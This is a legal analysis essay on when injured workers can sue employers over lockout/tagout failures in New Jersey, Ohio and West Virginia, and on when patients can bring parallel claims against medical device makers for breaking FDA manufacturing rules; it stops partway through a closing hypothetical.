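Lockout failures rarely look intentional. Someone forgets the padlock, the company trains its mechanics but not its night cleaners, or the written procedure leaves out a valve. Arthur Larson, who wrote the standard treatise on compensation law, argued that even an employer that knowingly tolerates a dangerous machine has only created the conditions for an accident, which is not comparable to an "intentional left jab to the chin". Under his approach, a lockout violation would almost never support a suit. But by 2012 about a dozen states had adopted a broader test, according to WorkCompWriter's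 *New Jersey OSHA Violation Is Insufficient to Show Necessary Level of Intent* (2012). They treat an employer as intending whatever it believes is substantially certain to follow from its conduct, much as Louisiana did in the Geismar cases.

### New Jersey: knowing that an injury is virtually certain

New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted the broader test in Millison v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours (1985) and set two conditions. The employer must know that its conduct is substantially certain to injure or kill an employee. The injury and its circumstances must also go beyond the ordinary facts of industrial life that the legislature meant workers' compensation to cover. A jury usually decides what the employer knew, and the judge decides whether the second condition is met. DuPont's workers could not sue over the company's decision to expose them to asbestos, but they could sue on their claim that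 company doctors had hidden their diagnoses.

In Rudolph Laidlow's case, the court applied this test to an injury from a machine. Laidlow fed metal bars by hand into a rolling mill. His employer had kept the mill's safety guard tied up since 1979 for speed and convenience. According to Laidlow, his supervisor had the guard lowered only when OSHA inspectors came. The rollers had already caught Laidlow's glove and a co-worker's, though both pulled their hands free. In the weeks before the accident, Laidlow asked three times for the guard to be restored. In December 1992 the mill caught his hand, and he lost parts of four fingers.

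The employer argued that it could not have been certain of an injury because nobody had been hurt in about 13 years. Long, writing for a unanimous court, answered that this reasoning would protect every employer from a suit over its first injury, and sent the case to a jury. She treated the company's deception of OSHA as evidence that it knew of the danger, because a firm that hides a machine from inspectors probably understands how dangerous it is. The close calls and the worker's warnings supported that inference, although a firm might also hide a violation to avoid a fine. The court declined to hold that removing a guard is always an intentional wrong.

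Lockout was at issue in *Mull v. Zeta Consumer Products* (2003). Lisa Mull worked on a winder, a machine that rolls plastic bags onto spools. When it jammed in March 1997, she pressed the stop button, lifted the cover and began to replace some broken ropes. The winder started by itself and she lost two fingers. Her expert reported that the company had removed the switches that stopped the machine whenever the cover was open, and had rewired the winder to start automatically with another machine. The winder had already injured another worker, and a third had complained about sudden start-ups. Several months before the accident, OSHA had cited the company for failing to provide lockout procedures.

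The court let Mull sue even though nobody accused her employer of deceiving OSHA. It counted the missing procedures in her favour, along with the altered machine, the earlier injury and the complaints. Justice Albin wanted a simpler rule that knowingly disabling a safety device is always an intentional wrong, except temporarily for repairs or similar reasons. Justice Zazzali proposed a rebuttable presumption that the employer knew harm was substantially certain, arguing that the employer has records of past injuries and cost decisions that the worker rarely has. Neither proposal became New Jersey law.

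*Crippen v. Central Jersey Concrete Pipe Co* (2003) is the closest New Jersey precedent for a firm that fails to carry out its own program. Harold Crippen controlled the flow of sand and gravel at a concrete pipe plant, and to reach the lever he had to walk along a plank above a hopper 17 feet deep. In June 1998 he fell in and suffocated. OSHA had cited the company in January 1997 for several serious violations, including having no lockout procedure and no written program for entering confined spaces. The safety manager sent OSHA a plan with an implementation date in March 1997, but the company left many of the hazards uncorrected. The manager later testified that he and two other managers had intended to satisfy OSHA first and finish the work afterwards.

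The court let the family's claim go to a jury because the company had deliberately failed to fix the violations and had allegedly deceived OSHA. Coleman's majority opinion read somewhat too much into the manager's testimony. The manager had admitted knowing that an employee could die in one of these spaces, which describes a risk rather than a certainty, and the lower court had read it that way. Verniero, joined by Justice LaVecchia, thought the case was close and would have dismissed it if not for the alleged deception. The company's failure to carry out its plan was therefore enough only because it had allegedly misled OSHA about the plan.

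*Kenneth van Dunk, Sr., et al. v. Reckson Associates Realty Corporation* (2012), which Justice LaVecchia wrote for the whole court, made the limit clearer. In August 2004 a construction supervisor sent Van Dunk into an unprotected trench for a task that should have taken a few minutes, and the trench collapsed on him. The supervisor admitted that he knew OSHA's requirements and had not followed them. OSHA found a wilful violation, which the employer did not contest, but LaVecchia held that the citation was only one factor. OSHA had called the violation wilful because the employer knowingly broke the rule, which did not mean the employer knew the trench would collapse in those few minutes. The supervisor's decision may have been grossly negligent, but gross negligence is not enough to let an injured worker sue the employer.

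This is still the law in New Jersey, according to *OSHA Violations* (Gelman, 2026), a post by a workers' compensation lawyer. The clearest example of how courts apply it to lockout is the New Jersey Appellate Division's decision in *Kyle Busby v. Seabrook Brothers & Sons, Inc* (2024). Busby had worked at a frozen vegetable plant for about three months when he was told to clean a mixing machine with an air hose. He switched it off, but someone apparently turned it back on, and a rotating screw pulled in his hand. Only the plant's mechanics had lockout training. A vice president said he assumed the other workers would learn the procedure by word of mouth.

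Busby lost without a trial. The court held that an OSHA violation lets a worker sue only if there is "something more", such as deception, a disabled safety device or a wilful failure to remedy past violations. OSHA had cited the plant for lockout violations in 2012, but those were in a different area, the ammonia room, and nobody had reported a previous injury or close call on this machine. The court went further than necessary by requiring an affirmative act by the employer, since Crippen's employer had faced trial for failing to act. Even without that requirement, the result is probably right under Van Dunk's case. The decision is unpublished and does not bind other courts, but its facts are very typical of lockout cases.

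### Ohio: a presumption with little reach

Ohio's courts once used a substantial certainty test too, and Long quoted an Ohio appeal decision in Laidlow's case to explain why an employer should not escape liability for an injury. Three years later, the Ohio legislature blocked most such suits. Section 2745.01 of the Ohio Revised Code requires a worker to prove that the employer acted with intent to injure, or with the belief that injury was "substantially certain". It then defines "substantially certain" as acting with deliberate intent to cause an employee to suffer an injury, so the worker must prove intent either way.

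Paragraph (C) of the statute creates a rebuttable presumption of intent to injure if the employer deliberately removes an "equipment safety guard" and an injury directly results. This resembles the rule that Zazzali proposed for New Jersey, but the Ohio Supreme Court has interpreted paragraph (C) narrowly.

In Hewitt v. L.E. Myers Co. (2012), an apprentice electrical lineman was burned while working without rubber gloves and sleeves. He argued that the company had removed a guard by letting him work without them. The court disagreed, defining a guard as a device that shields the operator from a dangerous part of the equipment, and removal as a deliberate decision to take off or otherwise eliminate that guard. Gloves and sleeves are personal items that the worker controls, so failing to require them does not count as removing a guard.

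Under the reasoning in Hewitt's case, a padlock and a written lockout procedure are more like gloves than a fixed cover. A procedure does not physically shield anyone, and a company that never wrote one has not removed it. A disconnected interlock, like the ones missing from Mull's winder, gives a worker a better argument. But the court in Hewitt's case took its definition of a guard from an earlier appeal decision, Fickle v. Conversion Technologies International (2011), which had refused to treat an emergency stop cable as a guard.

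A few weeks after Hewitt's case, the court decided Houdek v. ThyssenKrupp Materials (2012), which concerned claims outside the presumption. A warehouse company had sent Bruce Houdek to relabel stock in an aisle where vehicles operated, and one struck him. An appeal court had let him sue because a reasonable employer would have seen that an injury was substantially certain. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the statute requires a deliberate intent to injure, so it is no longer enough that a reasonable employer would have seen this.

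A worker who wins may still have trouble collecting the judgment. In Hoyle v. DTJ Enterprises (2015), the court held that the employer's insurance did not cover liability under this statute, even where the worker relied on the presumption. Without insurance, a small employer may be unable to pay a large judgment.

### West Virginia: five elements and a skipped assessment

West Virginia lets a worker sue an employer that acted with "deliberate intention". The name is misleading, because a worker can establish it without proving any wish to cause harm. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Disbursement where injury is self-inflicted or intentionally caused by employer*, the current text of section 23-4-2, the worker may instead prove five facts:

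1. A specific unsafe working condition presented a high degree of risk and a strong probability of serious injury or death.
2. Before the injury, the employer actually knew of the condition and of that risk.
3. The condition violated a safety statute or regulation that specifically applied to the work, or a written consensus standard of the industry.
4. The people who had this knowledge nevertheless intentionally exposed an employee to the condition.
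5. The condition directly caused a serious injury or death.

A company's own procedure does not meet the third element, because an industry standard must come from the industry, not one employer. A worker whose employer ignored its lockout procedure would therefore rely on OSHA's requirement to use the procedure. That requirement should meet the element fairly easily, because OSHA wrote it to prevent machines from starting or releasing energy during servicing.

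Knowledge is usually harder to prove. A firm that never studied its hazards can claim that it knew of none, and careful study would have created evidence against it. Chief Justice Davis addressed this problem in *Joseph E. Ryan v. Clonch Industries, Inc* (2006).

Joseph Ryan worked for Clonch, a lumber business. He was on his third day of cutting metal bands with tin snips when a piece struck his left eye and permanently blinded it. OSHA's rule on protective equipment, 29 CFR 1910.132(d), required Clonch to assess its workplace for hazards and certify in writing that it had done so. Clonch admitted that it had never made the assessment and did not require safety glasses. It argued that no supervisor had believed the job was dangerous, and that it had not identified any hazard requiring protection.

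Davis agreed that Ryan had little evidence of what the supervisors believed, but pointed out that an assessment would have left Clonch with either a record that the job was safe or a duty to supply glasses. The court held that an employer cannot deny that it realised a hazard existed if it broke a mandatory duty to look for hazards and looking might readily have revealed that one. Ryan still had to prove the other elements of the claim.

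The court also held that the assessment rule was specific enough, although it does not mention cutting metal bands, because it imposed a definite duty and could apply to the job. Justice Benjamin (2006) dissented because he considered it a general safety rule of the kind the legislature had excluded. Spilman's *Alert*, from a West Virginia law firm, made the similar point that the statute's wording suggests a rule must actually be specific to the work. The dissent has the better reading of "specifically applicable". The court's argument about knowledge is stronger, since otherwise a company could benefit from breaking the rule meant to make it notice dangers.

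The West Virginia Legislature had already tightened the knowledge element when the court decided Ryan's case. *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 744* (2005) replaced "subjective realization" with "actual knowledge", but the old wording applied because Ryan was injured before the change. The new wording might not have ended Davis's rule anyway, because the court had interpreted the old wording to require actual knowledge as early as 1991 and still created the rule.

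In 2015 the legislature changed the rule. Actual knowledge now "shall not be deemed or presumed", and a worker cannot prove it by showing what a more diligent supervisor would have known. Mondaq's *West Virginia's Amended Deliberate Intent Statute* called the amendments a needed clarification of this and other elements. But the legislature kept part of Davis's idea. A skipped inspection, audit or assessment can still be evidence of knowledge if a statute or regulation required it, it was specifically intended to identify the unsafe condition at issue, and the employer's failure to perform it was "intentional and deliberate".

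Ryan's case would be much harder to win under that wording. Clonch's managers may never have heard of the assessment rule, and if so, they did not deliberately ignore it. A general survey for protective equipment may not be "specifically intended" to find the danger in cutting metal bands. The amended statute also requires that the safety rule itself address the specific hazard, and the judge decides whether it does.

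The lockout rule's annual inspection fits the new wording better, because it is meant to check whether workers are following the procedure. If managers deliberately skip it for years while mechanics work without locks, a jury could treat that as evidence that they knew. The argument is weaker if the firm has no written procedure, because there is then nothing for the inspection to check. A firm that wrote nothing might therefore find it easier to deny knowledge than one that wrote a procedure and deliberately skipped the inspections.

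### One cleaner in three states

Suppose a food company employs a cleaner to wash a mixer at the end of each shift. She presses the stop switch, takes off the cover as her supervisor showed her, and reaches inside. A co-worker restarts the machine, and she loses three fingers. The company has no written lockout procedure for the mixer and trains only its mechanics in lockout. Nobody has been hurt on the mixer before, and OSHA has never cited the plant.

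| State | No written procedure | Inadequate procedure | Ignored procedure | Knowledge she must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Not enough alone | Not enough alone | Not enough alone; long practice and known close calls would help | The employer knew that injury was virtually certain; jurors may infer this from the circumstances |
| Ohio | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough, unless the employer meant to injure her | Deliberate intent to injure, presumed if the employer deliberately removed a guard and that caused the injury |
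| West Virginia | Can satisfy the rule-violation element | Can satisfy it if the procedure fell short of OSHA's rule | Can satisfy it through OSHA's duty to use the procedure | Actual knowledge of the condition and its high risk before the injury |

She would probably lose in New Jersey, because her case is nearly the same as Busby's. The result could change if OSHA had cited this mixer a year earlier and the plant manager had falsely told the agency that a procedure was now in place. Her case would then resemble Crippen's, and a jury could decide whether the lie showed that the company expected someone to be hurt.

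The same lie would help her much less in Ohio. The statute's presumption for misrepresentation covers toxic or hazardous substances, not machines. Her best argument would be that the company deliberately removed a guard by telling cleaners to take off the cover. The company would answer that workers took it off only for cleaning, with the power switched off, which hardly suggests a plan to injure them. She would probably lose there too.

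West Virginia gives her the best chance, although she could still lose. The missing procedure violates a specific federal rule, and a machine that can restart around someone's hands is plainly dangerous. Her injury would have to be serious, which in most cases means a permanent impairment rating of at least 13% along with serious disfigurement or loss of function. She would have trouble proving knowledge of the danger. The mechanics' training materials might show that the company knew its machines could restart and maim someone, but she would still need evidence that a supervisor knew the cleaners faced that risk at the mixer. Before the 2005 and 2015 amendments, the company might have been unable to deny knowing of the danger if it had never made the general hazard assessment.

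If she won, she could recover only the damages that exceeded her compensation benefits. A worker who relies on the five elements cannot receive punitive damages.

### When the plant is not the employer

If another firm employed the cleaner, exclusivity would protect that firm, and she could often sue the plant's owner for ordinary negligence. In most states, she could offer the lockout violation as evidence. OSHA's lockout rule requires the plant and an outside servicing firm to tell each other about their lockout procedures. If they never did, that may help explain why one crew restarted a machine while the other was inside it.

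Temporary workers are usually worse off. Carlton Hocutt worked at a New Jersey warehouse through an employee leasing agency and was injured in a forklift accident. In *Hocutt v. Minda Supply Co*, he argued that the warehouse had negligently told him to ride on the forklift as a passenger, in violation of federal safety rules. The New Jersey Appellate Division treated him as the warehouse's "special employee" and barred the claim, as Genova Burns' *A Forklift Operator Walks into a Bar* (2020) explains. This meant that both the warehouse and the agency that had formally hired him counted as his employers for workers' compensation.

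New Jersey courts decide who is a special employee largely by asking who controlled the work. This is awkward in lockout cases because a plant that trains temporary cleaners and supervises every step looks more like their employer, and so gains protection from negligence suits. An independent contractor's crew can more easily sue a plant that doesn't supervise them, but the plant can argue that safety was the contractor's job.

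### Blaming the machine or the missing lock

An injured worker who cannot sue the employer may sue the company that made the machine. Product liability law does not require proof that the maker intended harm. The worker might argue that the machine should have had an interlock that cut the power when someone opened it, or a guard that let workers clean it without reaching inside.

Such a suit can also uncover evidence against the employer. The trial judge dismissed the Crippen family's claim against the concrete company before the family obtained OSHA's complete file and the safety manager's testimony. They got both while investigating a possible product claim against equipment makers. They dropped that claim after finding no basis for it, but the evidence helped them revive the case against the employer.

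The maker usually argues that the employer's lockout failure caused the injury, because the machine could not have started with its power locked off, with or without an interlock. This is often true, but an accident can have more than one legal cause. The worker can reply that interlocks exist partly because people skip lockout, so the maker should have expected it. In New Jersey, a maker can be liable when an employer disables a safety device if that misuse was "objectively foreseeable", as Zazzali noted in Mull's case.

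The defence is more convincing when the maker offered a safer design and the employer declined it. Seabrook bought the upper part of its mixing machine in 2011 but not the matching conveyor, which had a barred cover. It instead used an old conveyor with a solid cover that workers had to remove for cleaning. Busby also sued several equipment companies, but all of them were dismissed. If they had gone to trial, they could have argued that Seabrook's choice of conveyor and lack of lockout training caused his injury, not anything they sold.

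Manufacturers have less success blaming the worker. In *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry* (1979), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a factory worker's carelessness is no defence when a defective machine injures the worker during an assigned task, because the worker has little choice about using it. Manufacturers continued to contest the limits of that rule, including in *Ronald J. Cavanaugh v. Skil Corporation* (2000), where the trial judge had refused to let a toolmaker rely on comparative negligence.

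Whether blaming the employer saves the maker money depends on the state. Zazzali explained that a New Jersey employer's immunity also protects it from having to reimburse a maker for damages paid to the employee. A maker found liable there may have to pay all the damages, even if the employer removed the safety devices. Ohio's apportionment statute, by contrast, lets jurors assign part of the fault to people the plaintiff didn't sue.

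The maker will therefore often want the jury to see the lockout records that the employee would have used against the employer. The February 2026 Eleventh Circuit ruling, which let a machine manufacturer use an OSHA judge's opinion, shows that courts may allow such evidence. A missing lockout procedure can help explain why the machine started, but it doesn't prove that the machine was well designed. A judge who admits the records may need to tell jurors to consider the two questions separately.

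## When can a patient sue over a broken device manufacturing rule?

Congress has barred states from demanding more of the riskiest medical devices than federal law does. The maker of an implanted heart device therefore often cannot lose a design case if it followed the federal rules, although a maker of factory machines can lose one even after following every applicable safety rule. A patient can still sue over a breach of a federal requirement if the breach caused the injury and state law already treated that kind of conduct as wrongful. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. Courts disagree about whether FDA's general manufacturing rules (CGMP) are definite enough to support such a claim, and about how much a patient must know about the maker's factory before seeing its records.

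### How a maker's own specifications come to bind it

FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. A new Class III device needs premarket approval unless it closely matches an older device. Justice Scalia described the approval process in the Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The maker files an application, typically several volumes long, with its safety studies, a list of components, the proposed label and a full account of how it will make the device. FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application and weighs the device's probable benefit against its probable harm. Approval does not guarantee that a device will work. FDA once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children using it survived.

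The maker's engineers choose the metal, the cleaning bath and the welding temperature, but once FDA approves the device, the maker needs its permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness. FDA requires the maker to build the device with "almost no deviations" from the specifications in its application, and 21 CFR 814.80 forbids production that conflicts with the conditions of approval. These specifications resemble the ventilation plan in Zeigler's case because the firm writes them and approval makes them binding.

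Most devices reach the market by a shorter route called 510(k), under which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In 2005 FDA authorised 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to only 32. Patients injured by a 510(k) device face fewer obstacles in court, for reasons the Supreme Court gave in 1996.

### Asking for too much, or only for federal enforcement

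Congress created this system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, after doctors and patients linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, to serious infections and several deaths. Under 21 U.S.C. 360k(a), states may not impose device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

The Supreme Court first interpreted those words at length in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), a Florida case about a pacemaker. FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) route, which focuses on equivalence, not safety. The Court held that this route imposed no specific federal requirement that could displace Florida's negligence law, and that FDA's general manufacturing and labelling rules did not displace it either. The Court also explained that Florida could award damages for breach of a state duty that matched a federal requirement. If Florida made the patient prove carelessness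 as well as a violation, the state claim would be narrower than the federal rule and so would not require the maker to do anything extra.

Charles Riegel's case concerned a Medtronic balloon catheter with premarket approval. In 1996 his doctor inflated it in his coronary artery to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight, and it burst. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, arguing that Medtronic had designed, labelled and made the catheter badly. The Court held, eight to one, that premarket approval creates specific federal requirements and that a negligence verdict counts as a state requirement. A patient therefore cannot argue that an approved device should have been safer than FDA required. Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped.

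Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Congress was worried about conflicting state approval systems, such as California's. More than 500 Dalkon Shield suits were pending by early 1976, and she found no sign that Congress meant to end suits like them. Justice Stevens agreed with her account of the history but voted with the majority because the statute's text reached further than its purpose. The Court preserved parallel claims, but the Riegels had argued too late that theirs were parallel.

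A second provision, 21 U.S.C. 337(a), requires that proceedings to enforce FDA's statute be "by and in the name of the United States". In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients sued over fraudulent statements allegedly made to FDA about orthopaedic bone screws. Judge Martin explained in *Mink v. Smith and Nephew* (2017) that the Supreme Court barred their claims because punishing fraud against FDA is the agency's responsibility. The Court distinguished these claims from traditional tort claims that do not depend on a duty owed to the agency.

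Courts call the room left for these suits a "narrow gap". Under the Eighth Circuit's decision in *In re Medtronic, Inc., Sprint Fidelis Leads* (Loken, 2010), the patient must sue over conduct that violates the federal statute, but must not sue merely because it violates the statute. At argument, the patients' lawyers gave the hypothetical example of a manufacturer whose approval required welds at 400 degrees but whose factory made them at 300. Small changes to that example alter whether the patient can sue.

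| What the patient alleges | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The approval required 400-degree welds and the maker used 300 | The claim can proceed if the weak weld caused the injury |
| The maker used 400 degrees, as approved, but a careful firm would have used 450 | Riegel bars the claim because it asks for more than federal law |
| The maker did not report broken welds to FDA | Many courts bar the claim under Buckman; others allow it if state law includes a matching duty to warn |
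| The approval set no temperature, and the maker failed to control its welding as the general rules require | Courts disagree |

Courts disagree over unreported failures because they differ on whom the maker owes a report to. Joseph Mink, whose metal hip implant allegedly released toxic levels of chromium and cobalt into his blood, argued that Smith & Nephew had failed to report problems to FDA. Martin rejected that theory because the maker owed the reports to the agency, but let Mink pursue his claim that the company had made his implant badly. The full Ninth Circuit had earlier allowed a failure-to-warn claim based on unreported problems in *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (Fletcher 2013). The best argument for allowing these claims is that doctors learn about device failures partly through FDA, so reporting to the agency can be a way of warning them.

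A patient whose claim avoids preemption must still prove negligence. In Florida, according to Martin, violating a federal requirement is prima facie evidence of negligence, which is enough to support a finding unless the maker rebuts it. A claim for negligence per se is riskier because it depends more heavily on the federal rule, and some states may not recognise it for FDA regulations. A careful patient would plead ordinary negligence in manufacturing and use the violation to prove it.

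Two device makers can owe different duties, as two refineries would if their own manuals set the legal standard. A weld made at 360 degrees would break federal law if the device's FDA approval required at least 400, but not if it required at least 350. This difference is easier to defend when FDA has assessed each design as a whole, because the maker with the lower minimum may have used a different metal or a thicker joint.

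### Are the general rules definite enough?

Approval documents do not cover every manufacturing step, so patients who sue often rely on the general rules in 21 CFR Part 820. Before 2026, those rules required manufacturers to control production, test products against specifications and keep defective parts out of the supply, among other things.

The argument against using them is that they are too general. FDA wrote in 1996 that because the regulation covers so many kinds of device, it "does not prescribe in detail how a manufacturer must produce a specific device". If a rule requires only suitable controls, jurors must decide which controls were suitable, and one jury might demand a test that another considered unnecessary. Either verdict would add something FDA never required. Makers can also cite Lohr, where the Court thought such rules too general to displace state law. It would be somewhat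 odd if rules too general to displace a state duty could still define its limits.

The argument for using the general rules starts from the statute, which refers to "any requirement" and doesn't limit the phrase to requirements written for one device. The Seventh Circuit relied on that wording in Bausch v. Stryker (2010). Margaret Bausch had received a Trident hip implant six days after FDA gave notice that a component was adulterated, according to Midpage's case summary, *Bausch v. Stryker Corp*. The implant failed, and the court allowed her to base state-law claims on the general rules. Riegel also supports that result, because Scalia wrote that states may provide damages for "a violation of FDA regulations", not just for departures from an approval. The Product Safety & Liability Reporter (2011) noted that Stryker's lawyers told the Supreme Court the Seventh Circuit had misapplied Riegel,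 but the justices declined to hear the case that October.

The text favours Bausch, but the vagueness objection is stronger when a patient challenges a maker's procedure than when the maker broke it. Suppose a maker's written procedure limits the residue on an implant, and its inspectors release a batch above that limit. The general rule requires controls and the maker's procedure supplies the number, so the jury does not have to invent a standard. If the patient instead argues that the limit itself was too generous, jurors must choose a better one, and they may be overruling FDA. The law firm Reed Smith has argued that FDA reviews a maker's quality controls before granting approval, so a patient who calls those controls inadequate is attacking the approval. That is a good argument against a claim that the procedure was poor, but it does not help a firm that failed to follow a good procedure.

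The courts also disagree less than the usual description of a split suggests. Tarloff (2011), in *Medical Devices and Preemption*, counted the Eighth Circuit among the courts that reject claims based on industry-wide rules. But the Sprint Fidelis patients had brought that court an unusually ambitious case. Medtronic had recalled the Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that carries signals between the heart and an implanted defibrillator, because it tended to fracture. The patients claimed damages for everyone who had one, on the theory that every wire was too likely to break. They also conceded that FDA had probably approved the spot welding they criticised. Loken called their challenge a "frontal assault" on FDA's decision to approve the wire. The patients had cited Part 820 only in general terms, and he held that they needed to identify a specific requirement in the wire's approval.

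The Eleventh Circuit seemed equally strict in Wolicki-Gables v. Arrow International (2011), which required patients to state parallel claims specifically in their complaints. In 2017, Judge Martin interpreted that decision as a ruling about a complaint that lacked detail. In a footnote, she agreed with the Seventh Circuit in rejecting the argument that only device-specific requirements can support a claim. The Eleventh Circuit now lets patients sue over violations of general rules, but it still expects them to identify what went wrong.

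### Pleading a specification that nobody outside can read

Patients struggle to supply detail because FDA generally keeps manufacturing methods confidential under 21 CFR 814.9. The Sprint Fidelis patients requested the approval file under the Freedom of Information Act and said the copies were too heavily redacted to show the specifications. A patient normally gets such documents through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. But under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) and Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009), a federal judge dismisses a complaint before discovery unless the facts it alleges make the claim plausible.

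Judge Melloy, dissenting in the Sprint Fidelis case, thought this combination could make parallel claims impossible, because a patient would need the specification to get past dismissal but could see it only afterward. He wanted the court to order Medtronic to produce the unredacted approval papers, which would have cost the company almost nothing, before demanding more detail from the patients. He objected that the ruling had ended more than 200 potentially sound lawsuits on a technicality.

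The expense of discovery is a sensible reason to refuse an open-ended search based on a suspected but unidentified violation, but a weak reason to withhold a few known documents. Judge Loken accepted that the patients' argument would have "considerable force" in a suit by one person injured by one defective device, but he rejected it largely because their lawyers had told the trial judge that they did not need discovery. Judge Melloy read the record differently, noting that one lawyer had asked for discovery at the start and warned that he might otherwise face a malpractice suit.

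Trial judges still required patients to make specific allegations in 2025 and 2026. Bexis (2025), writing on a defence lawyers' blog, collected more than a dozen such rulings. In Gallego v. Tandem Diabetes Care, a 2025 ruling from New York, the patient alleged a breach of "accepted standards" for managing device risks. The judge rejected the allegation because the patient had not identified the standards or shown that FDA had imposed them. Bexis collected the rulings to discredit Bausch, so they do not show how often patients succeed.

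In March 2026 another New York federal judge dismissed most of Wieder v. Advanced Bionics, about an infant's cochlear implant that had allegedly short-circuited when fluid got in. As Reed Smith reports, the family blamed a silicone sealant that workers applied by hand without proper quality control, and cited a recall and a study of high failure rates. The family named a specific manufacturing regulation only after a magistrate judge had recommended dismissal, and the district judge refused to consider it. The judge also held that the family had to identify a departure from the approval papers even though the papers were secret. Three negligence claims survived because the company had not argued that federal law barred them.

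### Oil on a knee, residue on a hip

Patients have managed to plead enough when public evidence pointed to a particular fault. In *Bass v. Stryker Corporation*, the Fifth Circuit revived a claim about the same line of hip implants as Bausch's. Alton Bass received his in August 2007, and two years later a surgeon found that its outer shell was too loose. Judge Haynes (2012), in *Bass v. Stryker Corporation*, identified five allegations that together made a plausible claim:

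1. Bass had received this type of shell.
2. Before his surgery, FDA had warned Stryker about excess microbial contamination in the final rinse of the shells.
3. Stryker later recalled shells, including the one in his hip.
4. His shell had come loose because bone had not grown into it.
5. Contamination and manufacturing residue are known to prevent that growth.

A year earlier, in Funk v. Stryker, the same court had dismissed a nearly identical claim because the complaint did not explain what had gone wrong in the factory or how it had caused the injury. The regulations were the same, but Bass had better facts, most of them from FDA's warning letter and the recall. Haynes held that he did not need a formal finding of a violation, and she doubted that any patient could supply much more before discovery. But a patient injured by a fault that FDA never noticed would find it much harder to write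 a complaint as detailed as his.

The decision let Bass continue his suit and put off part of the dispute over general rules. He could rely on those rules in his complaint, but the court expected him to prove at trial that Stryker had violated the more specific process that FDA had approved for the shell.

Brian Howard's case against Sulzer Orthopedics went further into the evidence. Sulzer had started applying the porous coating to its implants before machining the metal instead of afterwards. Lubricating oil got into the coating, and the FDA-approved cleaning process did not remove it. Thousands of implants failed to bond with bone, and Sulzer recalled about 40,000 hip shells and, later, some knee implants. Howard's knee implant was not from a batch that Sulzer had identified as affected, but a chemical test found traces of substances normally associated with mineral oil.

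Sulzer argued that it had followed the approved cleaning process, which was all that federal law required. Howard relied on section 820.70(h), which required makers to maintain procedures for removing such materials "to ensure" that they did not harm the device's quality. In *Howard v. Sulzer Orthopedics, Inc.* (2010), an unpublished Sixth Circuit decision, Judge Kethledge held that the maker had to get the oil off, not just follow a procedure for doing so. He relied mainly on FDA's comments and guidance, and added that the maker was better able than the patient to prevent contamination.

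Judge Guy dissented because he thought that the rule required only a procedure, and that the result would have been different if FDA had written "and ensure" instead of "to ensure". His reading fits the sentence a little better. It also avoids holding a maker liable for an outcome that an approved process failed to prevent. Kethledge admitted that both readings were reasonable. The court sent the case back without deciding whether there was enough evidence of oil on Howard's implant, or whether Oklahoma allowed negligence per se claims based on FDA rules.

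The sentence they argued about disappeared from Part 820 when FDA switched to ISO 13485 in February 2026. A patient whose implant was made before then should presumably still cite the old section, because it was in force at the time. For a newer implant, the complaint needs to identify the clause of the standard that the maker broke and the federal regulation that makes that clause binding. Citing an industry standard alone would invite the response the judge gave in Gallego's case.

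The new wording may weaken Howard's argument. Under the standard, makers must document their requirements for product cleanliness when they have to remove substances used in production. That sounds more like Guy's duty to have a procedure than Kethledge's duty to achieve a result. A patient could answer that FDA described the old and new requirements as substantially similar when it adopted the change. The standard is still general, so it does not settle whether general rules can support a claim. The change may still help patients indirectly if inspectors use their wider access to internal audits and put what they find in warning letters like the one Bass used.

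### A defect is not proof of a violation

Nicole Weber's case reached discovery, but she lost because she could not prove a violation. After a double mastectomy, she received silicone breast implants made by Allergan in December 2009. She then developed severe health problems, including significant vision loss, and had the implants removed in 2011. Her right implant had lost about 2.8% of its mass, whereas the label described a laboratory test in which more than 99% of the silicone stayed inside.

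In *Weber v. Allergan* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that this figure was a test result and not a promise about every implant. It followed *Walker v. Medtronic* (2012), in which the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim over an implanted pump that delivered 258% of the intended dose of pain medication and killed the patient. The pump's approval papers gave its accuracy as plus or minus 15%. The majority treated that range as a description of performance under ideal conditions, while the dissenting judge considered it a federal requirement.

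Under these decisions, a maker can be bound by its instructions to the factory, such as a welding temperature, but not by its descriptions of how the product should perform, such as an expected leak rate. The distinction is reasonable, but it can be hard on patients when a device misses its expected performance by as much as it did in Walker. It is also in tension with an earlier Sixth Circuit decision, Kemp v. Medtronic (2000), which treated a maker's whole submission as the federal requirement. Makers benefit from Kemp's broad view when they want to displace state law, and from the narrower view when a patient accuses them of missing their own figures.

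Weber's expert, a surgeon, testified that the leak showed a defect. But the surgeon admitted knowing nothing about how Allergan made the implant and had no opinion on whether the company had broken its manufacturing protocols. Allergan produced evidence that this implant had passed inspection. The trial judge thought the leak and Weber's illness might have been enough to reach a jury in an ordinary product case. But Owens explained that the failure of an approved device does not prove that the maker departed from its manufacturing process, because FDA approves some processes knowing that a few products will fail. He did not need to decide whether the general rules could support a claim, since Weber had not shown a breach of those either.

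Weber had sued in 2012 and had won one appeal against dismissal. Her case suggests that access to the maker's records is of limited use without an expert who can compare them with the specifications. The Ninth Circuit later applied her case at a much earlier stage of litigation. In *Ebrahimi v Mentor Worldwide* (2020), it quoted the requirement to show a deviation when it upheld the pretrial dismissal of a patient's manufacturing claim.

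### From a broken weld to causation

Suppose a patient has an implanted defibrillator whose wire breaks at a weld, causing repeated painful shocks. The device's approval requires welding at 400 degrees, but she doesn't know that. She does have her surgical record with the wire's serial number, a laboratory report on where the wire broke, a recall notice that covers it, and an FDA letter criticising the factory's control of welding.

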